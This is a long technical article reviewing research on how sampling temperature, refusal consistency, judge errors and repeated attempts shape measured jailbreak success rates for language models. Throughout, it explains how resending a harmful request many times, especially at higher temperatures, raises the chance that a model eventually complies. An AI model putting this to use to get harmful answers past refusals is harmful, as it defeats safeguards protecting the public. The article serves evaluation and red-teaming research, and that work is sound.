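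Compliance with a harmful request probably follows the same curves when the judge counts only usable answers, since a usable answer also takes many sensible tokens in a row. A request that the model refuses at a temperature of 0 would then become more dangerous up to some temperature and less dangerous beyond it. The temperature at which the decline begins depends on the truncation. Howard and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, with its default top-p of 0.9 and no other truncation, produced degenerate text in 70.5 per cent of completions at a temperature of 1.5 and in nearly all at 2. They switched that model to a different truncation method, which kept its text coherent.

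Incoherence could also explain the falling success rates. Vicuna and Mistral might have complied less at a temperature of 1 because more of their responses went off topic, rather than because they refused more often. The published rates don't distinguish off-topic responses from refusals, since the judge answered only yes or no.

### How strong the evidence is

Chan and colleagues report "a strong correlation between temperature and jailbreaking success". They give no coefficient, but the averages in the table above are enough to calculate one. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely points follow a straight line. Across the five temperatures, it is 0.88 for Llama 2, 0.94 for ChatGPT, −0.82 for Vicuna and −0.94 for Mistral. These values are far enough from zero to make "strong" defensible. But a correlation can be strong even when the effect is small, and here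 the success rates varied by only two or three percentage points across the whole range of temperatures.

The paper includes no significance test, so it is harder to tell whether changes that small are more than chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the common convention that a difference is significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If all 2,880 responses at each temperature were independent, the four changes from temperature 0 to 1 would be between 2.1 and 3.1 standard errors, so all of them would be significant.

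They aren't independent, however. At a temperature of 0, the three repeats of an input always got the same label, so the second and third added no information. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question for this reason. Counting only the 960 different inputs makes the standard errors 1.7 times as large. The changes are then between 1.2 and 1.8 standard errors, and none of them passes. This method is somewhat too strict, because the repeats sometimes differed at a temperature of 1 and so added some information.

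Two further corrections would probably have opposite effects on the test's sensitivity. The first is to compare each input's result at temperature 0 with its own result at 1, since the team used the same inputs at both. This paired comparison removes the variation that comes from some inputs being easier to refuse than others, so it would probably make the test more sensitive. The second is to account for the reuse of 40 questions and 24 prompts across the 960 inputs. Responses that share a question or a prompt probably resemble one another, so they provide less independent evidence than responses to 960 unrelated inputs would. In one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error. Both corrections require the individual responses, which the team put on GitHub, rather than the published averages.

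Renze's *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, from the same period, did test for statistical significance. It gave nine models multiple-choice problems at temperatures from 0 to 1.6 and found no significant effect between 0 and 1. This doesn't contradict the jailbreak study, because solving problems is different from refusing requests, but it suggests caution about reading a trend into small differences over the same range.

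The control results are another reason for caution. The team described the success rates on plain questions as "somewhat consistent" across temperatures and concluded that temperature matters in combination with jailbreak prompts. Yet Vicuna's rate on plain questions fell from 10.8 per cent at a temperature of 0 to 8.3 per cent at 1. That 2.5-point drop is nearly as large as the 3-point drop that the team counted as a trend with jailbreak prompts. The smaller drop is a difference of three responses out of 120, so it is reasonable to treat it as noise, but then the control was too small to detect an effect of the size found in the main experiment.

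The revised hypothesis needs a test on new data, because the team formed it after seeing how four models behaved. If each model's rate had been equally likely to rise or fall, the two low rates would have risen and the two high rates fallen one time in 16. The team acknowledged that confirming the hypothesis would take more experiments and a closer analysis of the responses, and that nobody yet knew the boundary between a "low" rate and a "high" one. There may be no such boundary, because two models with the same rate can move in opposite directions, as in the third example above.

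The choice of prompts also limits the results. Most of the jailbreak prompts were written for ChatGPT, and according to the paper, attacks aimed at the other models might succeed at different rates. Better-targeted prompts would change the temperature trend as well as the starting rates, because they would change how much more likely a model is to refuse each request than to comply, and the size of that gap determines how much temperature can affect the outcome.

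The earlier researchers whose prompts the team used had counted a jailbreak only when the model gave specific steps. Chan and colleagues used a broader definition that included responses showing a willingness to go along with the user's intent. They reasoned that harmful content might follow later in the conversation, and gave an example in which it did. That is reasonable to measure, but it puts a promise to help in the same category as working instructions. A change in temperature could therefore turn many promises into instructions, or the reverse, without changing the success rate. Under the profanity rule, a response that swore at the user and refused would also count as a jailbreak. The judge's error rate of 8.5 per cent is about three times as large as the changes under study, which matters if it made more mistakes at some temperatures than at others.

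The team advised defenders to raise the temperature of models with a high jailbreak success rate and lower it for models with a low one. Even if the reported numbers are accurate, this would offer little protection. Vicuna still complied with 83.5 per cent of the jailbreak inputs at the highest temperature tested. Replacing it with Llama 2 at a temperature of 0 would have cut the rate by about 61 percentage points, roughly twenty times the largest change in any of the four models between temperatures of 0 and 1.

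## Whether the same request is refused every time

Suppose that two models each receive 100 harmful requests and comply with 10 per cent of them on average. The first always complies with the same 10 requests and always refuses the other 90. The second has a 10 per cent chance of complying with any of the 100. They have the same attack success rate but differ in consistency, which is whether a model treats a request the same way each time it receives it. If a tester sends one request five times, the first model never gives mixed results. The second does so with a probability of

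$$1 - 0.9^5 - 0.1^5 \approx 0.41$$

where the two subtracted terms are the chances of five refusals and of five compliant answers. A developer who tested the second model twice would get two lists of about ten failures, with only one request in common on average, and would learn little from either list about which requests need work.

Averages like those of Chan and colleagues can't show the difference between these two models. Larsen measured consistency directly in a study released in December 2025 and revised in October 2026.

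### One request under 20 configurations

He tested four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B (8B means 8 billion parameters). Of his 876 requests, 385 came from HarmBench and 491 from AdvBench, another public collection. He sent them without a jailbreak or a system prompt, and he switched off top-p and top-k so that neither would exclude any tokens. Each model responded to every request at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five random seeds at each temperature. This produced 20 responses per request from each model, or 70,080 in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, classified each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

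Larsen's stability index for a request is the share of its responses that have the most common label:

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{\max(n_{\text{refuse}},\, n_{\text{partial}},\, n_{\text{comply}})}{N}$$

One request for copyrighted material got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. A request that always gets the same label has an index of 1. The lowest possible index with 20 responses is 0.35, from a split of 7, 7 and 6. He calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8.

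The flip rate, shown in this table, is the percentage of requests that get more than one label. It is stricter than the index, since a request with 19 refusals and one partial answer has an index of 0.95 but still counts as a flip. It also rises with the number of runs, so the last column, which covers all 20 configurations, isn't comparable with the others, which cover five runs each.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 |
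|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |
| Average | 7.8 | 13.9 | 16.8 | 19.4 | 24.9 |

More than half of the average increase comes between temperatures of 0 and 0.3. The two-token formula from the previous section may explain why. If refusal leads by only 0.3 points, the model never complies under greedy decoding but does so 27 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.3 and 43 per cent at 1. If refusal leads by 4 points, the model almost never complies at 0.3 and does so 1.8 per cent of the time at 1. A low temperature is therefore enough to reveal the requests where refusal only narrowly leads, and higher temperatures mostly add occasional compliance where it leads by more.

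The average index fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. Temperature had a statistically significant effect on stability (p < 0.001), but the effect was small (Kendall's W = 0.038, on a scale from 0 to 1). Most requests got the same label at every temperature.

But full compliance was also lowest at a temperature of 1, perhaps because some of the text was incoherent. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that 1 was the safest of the four settings.

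### Which labels change

The flip rate counts a flip from refusal to a hedged, partial answer the same as a flip from refusal to full instructions, although the first is less serious. Larsen therefore rescored the responses with two labels. The average flip rate fell from 24.9 to 17.8 per cent when partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11.4 per cent when they counted as refusals.

He doesn't break the figure down further, but we can do so by subtraction. Requests that got only refusals and partial answers stop flipping when partial answers count as refusals, so they make up 24.9 − 11.4, or 13.5 per cent of all requests. Requests that got only partial and full answers stop flipping when partial answers count as compliance, and they make up another 7.1 per cent. That leaves 4.3 per cent, or about one request in 23, that got both an outright refusal and full compliance among its 20 responses.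 This is a much smaller problem than "a quarter of requests flip" suggests, though a developer would still want to know about it.

Much of the instability comes from copyright requests. Among the 112 that Larsen identified by keyword, the average index was 0.568 and 89.3 per cent were unstable, compared with 22 per cent of hacking requests and none of the 15 on self-harm. He suggests that the models lack a clear classification of reproducing copyrighted text as harmful or harmless. It is unclear exactly how much of the total this explains. About 100 of the copyright requests were unstable, and his analysis of Llama, which used a different judge, found about 125 unstable requests of every kind. But the copyright, hacking and misinformation figures already add up to 132, so either some requests fall into two categories or the figures come from different sets of labels. A test without copyright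 requests would still probably have found far fewer unstable ones.

Larsen also found that requests the models complied with more often were less stable, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70 in the four models. He interprets this as inconsistency on borderline requests. But some of the correlation is arithmetic. When a model refuses nearly everything, a request that gets any compliance will usually have mixed labels, so the most stable requests are those the model never complies with.

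### How far the judges agree

For his closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, which gave the model a flip rate of 32 per cent across the 20 configurations instead of Claude's 27.3. Both judges labelled the responses of Llama and Qwen 2.5, and they agreed on 89.1 per cent of them. That sounds high, but both called most responses refusals, so they would often have agreed by chance. From the published counts, two judges who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree 71.2 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the judges closed:

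$$\kappa = \frac{0.891 - 0.712}{1 - 0.712} = 0.62$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Larsen calls the kappa of 0.62 substantial, but it is near the bottom of the range usually described that way. The Llama judge agreed with 99 per cent of Claude's refusal labels, but with only 47 per cent of its partial-compliance labels and 49 per cent of its full-compliance labels. Of the 2,915 responses that Claude labelled as full compliance, the Llama judge labelled 32 per cent as refusals.

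When he kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8 to 17.5 per cent, so disputed labels don't explain all of the instability. He points out that the drop doesn't measure judge error, because the disputed responses may be exactly the ones in which the model's behaviour changed.

### How many responses recover the majority label

A tester who sends each request once may get an unusual response. To estimate how often this happens, Larsen compared small samples of Llama 3.1 8B's responses with the majority label from all five runs at the same temperature. The table shows the percentage of requests on which the two agreed, according to the Llama judge.

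| Temperature | One response per request | Three responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| 0.3 | 95.1 | 97.4 |
| 0.7 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| 1 | 90.3 | 94.8 |

With all 20 configurations pooled, a single response matched the overall majority 92.5 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 95.1 per cent with three responses and 97.8 per cent with ten.

These percentages overstate the reliability of small samples, because the reference label comes from the same responses. Suppose a request has an exactly even chance of refusal and compliance. It has no true majority label, but any five responses will produce one, and a response picked from those five will match it 69 per cent of the time on average. A fresh sixth response would match it only half the time. The table's figures for one response are also just averages of the stability index, which is defined as the chance that a randomly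 chosen response has the most common label. The 90.3 per cent figure, for example, is the average index at a temperature of 1 under the Llama judge.

The majority label also isn't always what a security test needs. If a model refuses a request four times out of five, the majority label is "refusal", but anyone who keeps repeating the request can expect an answer before long.

### Why responses vary at temperature 0

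Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the five seeds at a temperature of 0 should have produced identical responses. Larsen found that the responses matched byte for byte on 73.4 per cent of requests for Llama 3.1 8B, but on only 17.6 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The variation starts with rounding. In floating-point arithmetic, computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model's token scores come from many such additions, so a different order can change their last digits.

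*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the changing order to the way servers group requests. Servers process requests in batches to save time, and their software adds numbers in an order that suits the size of the batch. The scores for one user's request therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The post argues that a common explanation, that processors working in parallel finish unpredictably, plays no part in ordinary use, because a server that processes exactly the same group of requests twice will compute the same scores.

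If one token is well ahead, a change in the last digit of its score makes no difference. When two tokens nearly tie, greedy decoding may pick the other one, and the rest of the response then follows from it. Thinking Machines Lab ran a test on Qwen3-235B, which is about 20 times the size of the largest model Larsen tested. It asked the model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

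*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that token probabilities vary negligibly when they are close to 0 or 1 and significantly when they are between 0.2 and 0.8. A busy server may therefore change a borderline refusal but should not change a firm one.

Most changes in wording do not change the label. At a temperature of 0, Qwen 2.5's wording varied on 82.4 per cent of requests and its label on 9.2 per cent (81 requests). Some of those label changes came from the judge, Claude, which Larsen ran at its default temperature of 1. On the 154 requests where Qwen's five responses were identical, Claude still gave mixed labels to 9. At the same rate, judge noise alone would produce about 51 flips across all 876 requests, compared with the 81 observed. This extrapolation is rough, and the rate for Llama was far lower (1 request in 643), but the flip rates at a temperature of 0 still overstate how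 often the models changed their behaviour.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) also supports a low figure. Only 12 to 58 per cent of greedy responses were identical between runs, depending on the model, but the refusal label changed in 1.0 to 4.3 per cent of cases. Changes to and from refusal nearly cancelled out, so the average refusal rate hardly changed.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) isolated the effect of batching by sending the same prompts to three small models in batches of different sizes. Under automatic scoring, safety labels changed in 0.51 per cent of comparisons. One person then reviewed 63 apparent changes by hand and accepted only 17, since many of the others were just reworded refusals. This lowered the estimate to about 0.16 per cent. In an extension to 15 models, rates ranged from 0 to 2.39 per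 cent, and compliance turned into refusal about twice as often as the reverse.

Larsen's 7.8 per cent counts any change across five runs, so it is not directly comparable with Kadadekar's figure. His published averages imply that two greedy runs would disagree on roughly 4 per cent of requests, which is still many times Kadadekar's figure. The copyright requests, the third label and the noisy judge probably explain part of the gap.

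### Making the responses repeatable

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the random draw, so removing numerical variation requires changing the software that does the arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab wrote "batch-invariant" routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had appeared to change and saw 22 changes with the standard software and none with the batch-invariant version.

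Making a model's output repeatable slows it down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that took 26 seconds with standard software took 42 with the improved deterministic version. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling 11 requests at once, where making one of them deterministic cut total output by 56 per cent because the whole batch had to use the slower routines. Later systems have reduced the slowdown without removing it, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which opposes determinism as a goal. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) instead explores training the model so that its top tokens tie less often.

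For a safety test, the second approach has an advantage over the first. Deterministic software settles every near-tie the same way each time, so a tester would see five identical refusals with no sign that the model had only narrowly refused. The same request may still get an answer on another machine, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the processors also change greedy responses.

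### Larger models and reasoning models

No one appears to have repeated Larsen's experiment on models with more than 12 billion parameters, or on models set to write out their reasoning before they answer, though several studies come close. Larsen names larger models as an open question.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sent 90 requests to four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, 100 times each at a temperature of 0. In every model, some requests that had looked safe after three responses produced a failure within 100. As the temperature rose to 0.8, the average failure rate stayed roughly level in three models but fell from about 8 to 3 per cent in the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B. Most of that fall must have come from fewer garbled responses, because Broadwater counts gibberish as a failure, and harmful or evasive answers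 made up only 1.7 percentage points of that model's rate at a temperature of 0. The study doesn't give a stability index.

Howard and colleagues tested how well refusals under greedy decoding survive sampling. Their models, including one with 27 billion parameters, kept between 84 and 98 per cent of these refusals even at a temperature of 2. For newer commercial models, *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) reports behavioural consistency of 87 to 89 per cent for Claude models and 75 per cent for GPT-5.2. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools, found that repeated runs exposed further failures in every model it covered.

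Reasoning models can also vary in their responses because they sample their reasoning before their answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, separated these two stages in four open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of reasoning and then five answers from each chain, at a temperature of 0.6, and scored every answer for compliance from 0 to 1. In all four models, scores varied less among answers from the same chain than among all the answers to a prompt. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003. For some prompts, the standard deviation was close to 0.5 across all answers but close to 0 within each chain, as it would be if one chain led only to answers scoring 0 and another only to answers scoring 1.

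Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't vary the temperature, so their results don't show whether reasoning makes refusals more or less consistent as it rises. Larsen's data might contain a hint, because Qwen 3 8B, one of the four reasoning models in Yamaguchi and colleagues' study, had the highest flip rate at temperature 0 in his. But he doesn't report whether the model reasoned before answering. If it did, his 512-token limit may have cut off some responses before the answer.

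Outside testers can no longer fully replicate a test on some of the most capable models. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) found, when its tests of Claude gave varying results, that Anthropic's current Claude models reject any request that sets the temperature. Testers can still send these models the same request many times, but they can't tell whether a changed answer comes from random sampling, server load or an unannounced update.

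## One attempt or many: how the definition of success changes the result

If a tester sends a request 50 times and gets 47 refusals and 3 answers, the average success rate for that request is 6 per cent. If the test requires only one answer, the request counts as a full success for the attacker. A change in temperature can raise one of these measures while lowering the other.

### The one-shot rate and the any-of-K rate

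Statisticians distinguish an estimate, the number a test produces, from the estimand, the quantity the tester wants to know. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this distinction to jailbreaking and argue that two success rates are worth comparing only if their estimands are comparable. Drawing more samples makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't make estimates of two different quantities comparable.

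Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model complies with request $i$ on one attempt under a fixed configuration. The one-shot rate is the average of these probabilities over all $n$ requests. The any-of-K rate is the average probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts:

$$\text{one-shot} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{any-of-}K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

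The second formula follows from the probability of refusal. The model refuses a single attempt with probability $1-p_i$. If the attempts are independent, it refuses all $K$ of them with probability $(1-p_i)^K$, so the attacker gets at least one answer with probability $1-(1-p_i)^K$.

Two tests each use 100 requests. In case A, the model always complies with 20 requests and never with the other 80. In case B, it complies with each of 20 requests with probability 0.8 and with each of the other 80 with probability 0.05. The one-shot rate is 20 per cent in both cases, since 20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.05 = 20.

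| Attempts per request, K | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | 38% |
| 10 | 20% | 52% |
| 50 | 20% | 94% |

Repeating a request doesn't help the attacker in case A. In case B, if a request has a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is only 7.7 per cent.

For a given one-shot rate, the any-of-K rate is lowest when each request either always succeeds or always fails, as in case A, and highest when every request has the same probability of success. Greedy decoding produces results close to case A. A higher temperature moves the probabilities away from 0 and 1, so the any-of-K rate can rise even if the one-shot rate stays the same.

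The two-token formula used earlier to explain Chan and colleagues' results shows how large this effect can be. In that formula, $d$ is how far refusal's score exceeds compliance's. The table adds any-of-50 rates to two of the example tests from that discussion.

| Requests in the test | Rate | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 with d = 4, 20 with d = −4 | One-shot | 20% | 21.1% | 27.2% |
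| | Any-of-50 | 20% | 67.7% | 99.9% |
| 70 with d = 10, 30 with d = −1 | One-shot | 30% | 21.9% | 19.1% |
| | Any-of-50 | 30% | 30.2% | 50.0% |

In the first test, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 adds about 1 percentage point to the one-shot rate and 48 points to the any-of-50 rate. In the second, raising it from 0 to 2 cuts the one-shot rate by more than a third but increases the any-of-50 rate by two thirds. An evaluator could accurately report from the second test that the higher temperature made the model safer or more dangerous, depending on which rate they used.

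### Forty-nine configurations of Llama 2

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real model. They sent 100 harmful requests to chat versions of Llama 2 under 49 configurations that differed in temperature, top-k or top-p. For each request they drew 49 responses per configuration, for a total of 240,100 responses per model. This let them compare 49 attempts under one configuration with one attempt under each of the 49. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2, because the original list stopped at 1.

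For the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures. The any-of-49 rate rose with temperature, top-k and top-p. As the temperature increased, the chance of success fell for many requests, but more requests went from practically no chance to a small one. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the high success rates came from varying the sampling and counting a request as successful if any attempt succeeded, and that the configuration alone had little effect. This conclusion fits the 13-billion-parameter model better than the 7-billion one, whose one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature.

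Their list of configurations came from Huang and colleagues (2023). According to Chouldechova and colleagues, that paper reported success rates of 89 per cent for varying the sampling settings and 31 per cent for GCG, an attack that alters the prompt. The first figure was based on 392 responses per request (eight under each configuration) and the second on one. If a model answers a request 1 per cent of the time, 392 attempts have a 98 per cent chance of producing at least one answer. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival. A fairer test would also have allowed GCG 392 attempts, using the different prompts it generates as it runs.

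Inconsistent terminology makes such mismatches hard to spot. Some papers use "Top-1" for the any-of-K rate, while others use it for the success rate of the single best jailbreak across all requests. If one jailbreak works on 30 of 100 requests and another on a different 30, the rate is 60 per cent under the first definition and 30 per cent under the second.

A jailbreak's any-of-K rate also needs a baseline with the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a large comparison by Chu and colleagues that gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request but sent the plain requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, 31 per cent of the plain requests succeeded. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2, 83 per cent succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had a reported rate of 88 per cent, and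 most of the others were below 60 per cent. The two teams used different judges, so the 5-point gap means little, but a method that scores 60 per cent with 50 attempts has not been shown to beat resending the plain request.

The 83 per cent isn't the share of dangerous requests that Llama 2 would help with. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some of the 160 requests aren't harmful, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Among the ten requests about political activity, they found one where complying would clearly break the policy being tested, seven borderline cases and two where complying wouldn't break it. Some of the counted successes may also have been mistakes by the judge, a risk that grows with the number of attempts.

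### When the judge is wrong

If a judge mistakes 2 per cent of refusals for compliance, and its mistakes are independent, a request that the model always refuses still has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false success in 50 responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes this build-up of false positives as a realistic and previously unexamined threat to evaluations. High temperatures probably make the problem worse, because more varied responses give the judge more chances to make a mistake.

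A judge's errors distort the one-shot rate too. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship as

$$\text{expected rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes.

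In their example, two systems each have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of responses from both. Yet the expected rates are 0.60 for the first system and 0.46 for the second. These figures imply a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 for the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 for the second. The judge overcounts compliance in the first system's responses and undercounts it in the second's, which its overall accuracy would not show.

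Judges can make more errors on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for compliance, though they rarely made that mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave one attack a success rate of 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave it 64 per cent on Haiku and 36 per cent on Sonnet.

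Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured what share of real successes judges detect, and what share of the successes they report are real. A purpose-built classifier detected 97.4 per cent of real successes, and 83.5 per cent of those it reported were real, so it would report about 117 successes for every 100 that occurred. Three general language models used as judges detected between 6 and 65 per cent of real successes, and the worst of them would report about 7 for every 100. Changing the judge could therefore affect a published rate far more than any change in temperature.

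A judge can also make temperature seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose the judge makes more mistakes on the rambling text that a model writes at a higher temperature, so that its TPR falls by $e$ and its FPR rises by $e$. The measured rate then changes by

$$-e\alpha + e(1-\alpha) = e(1-2\alpha)$$

With $e$ at 5 percentage points, a true rate of 25 per cent appears 2.5 points higher and a true rate of 85 per cent appears 3.5 points lower. Chan and colleagues found that low rates rose and high rates fell by about these amounts. The formula has the same form as the one for their counting argument, so one can't tell from the average rates whether the model is less consistent or the judge is less accurate.

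Evidence that judges are sensitive to style supports this concern. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changes such as the style of a response could raise the share of harmful responses that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. They didn't test temperature in that comparison, but a higher temperature also changes how a response reads.

If testers know a judge's error rates, they can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both solve the relationship above for the true rate:

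$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For the two systems in the example, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 and (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, which are both 0.5. The tester estimates the TPR and FPR by having people label a sample of responses.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If the TPR is 0.4 and the FPR is 0.3, the correction divides by their difference, 0.1, so an error of 1 percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected one. Reusing error rates from one model or temperature for another also assumes that the judge is equally reliable on both, so a tester comparing temperatures of 0 and 1 needs human labels from each.

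### Two readings of the same result

If a higher temperature leaves the one-shot rate at 20 per cent but doubles the any-of-50 rate, the setting matters little against an attacker who gets only one attempt, because the average response is no more likely to be harmful, but it matters a great deal against an attacker who can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

The one-shot rate fits ordinary use, in which many people each ask once and accept what they get. Broadwater estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of requests by the failure rate. Cases A and B would both produce about 20 harmful responses per 100 requests, even though their any-of-50 rates differ by 74 points. Small changes in the average rate still matter when there are many requests. In Broadwater's first experiment, the failure rate of Gemma 3N, a small open model, rose from about 5.5 per cent at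 a temperature of 0 to 7.6 per cent at 1. That increase would produce about 21,000 more failures per million similar requests.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. Broadwater found that, at a temperature of 0, Gemma 3N gave harmful responses about 4 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B. The ratio rose to 11 when he also counted other responses that should have been refusals, and fell to 2.5 when he added gibberish, which GPT-OSS produced far more often.

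The any-of-K rate fits an attacker who can keep trying and recognise a useful answer. $K$ should be the number of attempts the attacker could realistically make. If the operator suspends an account after ten attempts, the relevant figure for case B is 52 per cent rather than 94, unless the attacker can open more accounts. The rate overstates the danger from someone who can't tell working instructions from plausible nonsense, because that person wouldn't know which of the 50 responses to use.

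Some attackers need a jailbreak to work every time, for instance because they have built it into an automated system. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose counting a success only if all $k$ evaluations find a harmful response. With $k = 10$, case B's rate would be about 2 per cent and case A's would be 20 per cent. Across the 11 combinations of attack, model and judge they tested, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points.

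But those ten verdicts came from running the judge repeatedly on the same response, and the fall disappeared when the judge's temperature was 0. The fall therefore measured how often the judge gave different verdicts on the same response. In the largest case, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut the all-of-10 rate from 86 to 32 per cent. A judge at temperature 0 gives more repeatable verdicts, though it may repeat the same mistake.

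Monteuuis and colleagues also varied the temperature of the model under attack. This changed success rates by up to 18 points with no consistent direction, and they concluded that testers needn't report the temperature. Their evidence is too weak to support that advice. Each evaluation used only ten requests, so changing one label shifted the success rate by 10 points, and effects of 2 or 3 points like those in Chan and colleagues' study would have been undetectable. The tests also didn't measure the chance of at least one success in many fresh responses, the measure on which temperature had its clearest effect on Llama 2.

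### Estimating the risk of many attempts from a few

Measuring an any-of-1,000 rate directly on 159 requests takes 159,000 responses, and a tester would have to repeat this for every temperature. Several teams have therefore tried to predict the rate from smaller samples.

No prediction is necessary if the tester has at least $K$ responses per request. With $n$ responses, of which $c$ complied, the estimate for one request is

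$$1-\binom{n-c}{K}\bigg/\binom{n}{K}$$

The any-of-$K$ estimate is the share of all possible groups of $K$ responses that contain at least one success. If 2 of 10 responses complied, the any-of-5 estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78 per cent. A tester might instead calculate 1 − 0.8⁵ from the observed rate of 0.2, which gives 67 per cent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) used simulations to show that this shortcut is biased, whereas the first method is correct on average.

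The shortcut produces the largest errors when the tester extrapolates far beyond the sample. A request with a true success probability of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts. The shortcut would then predict no successes in 1,000 attempts either, although at least one is almost certain.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by estimating how the probabilities are spread across all requests. They assume that the spread follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $a$ and $b$. They choose the values that best fit the observed counts, so a request with no successes can still have a small probability. If $R_n$ is the measured any-of-$n$ rate, the prediction for a larger number of attempts $N$ is

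$$R_N \approx 1-(1-R_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

A lower $a$ means that more requests have probabilities close to 0. If 60 per cent of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $a$ is 0.4, the formula predicts 84 per cent within 1,000. If $a$ is 0.1, it predicts only 68 per cent, because more of the remaining requests are extremely hard.

The team tested the method on 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges, using 100 attempts per request to predict the any-of-1,000 rate. The method's average error was 1.66 percentage points, and its largest was about 6. The shortcut's average error was 12.04 points; its estimate was too low in 11 cases and exactly right in the other.

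They also found that the number of attempts can change which attack looks more effective. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the Text Augmentation attack had a lower success rate than the ADV-LLM attack after one attempt, but a higher one by the 15th.

The accuracy figures measure how well Feng and colleagues predicted the judge's results, which may differ from the true risk. For the same attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of at least one success in 1,000 attempts was 97.6 per cent with one judge and 88.0 per cent with the other. Over 1,000 attempts, even a judge with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would have a 63 per cent chance of marking at least one refusal as a success if the model refused every time, again assuming independent errors.

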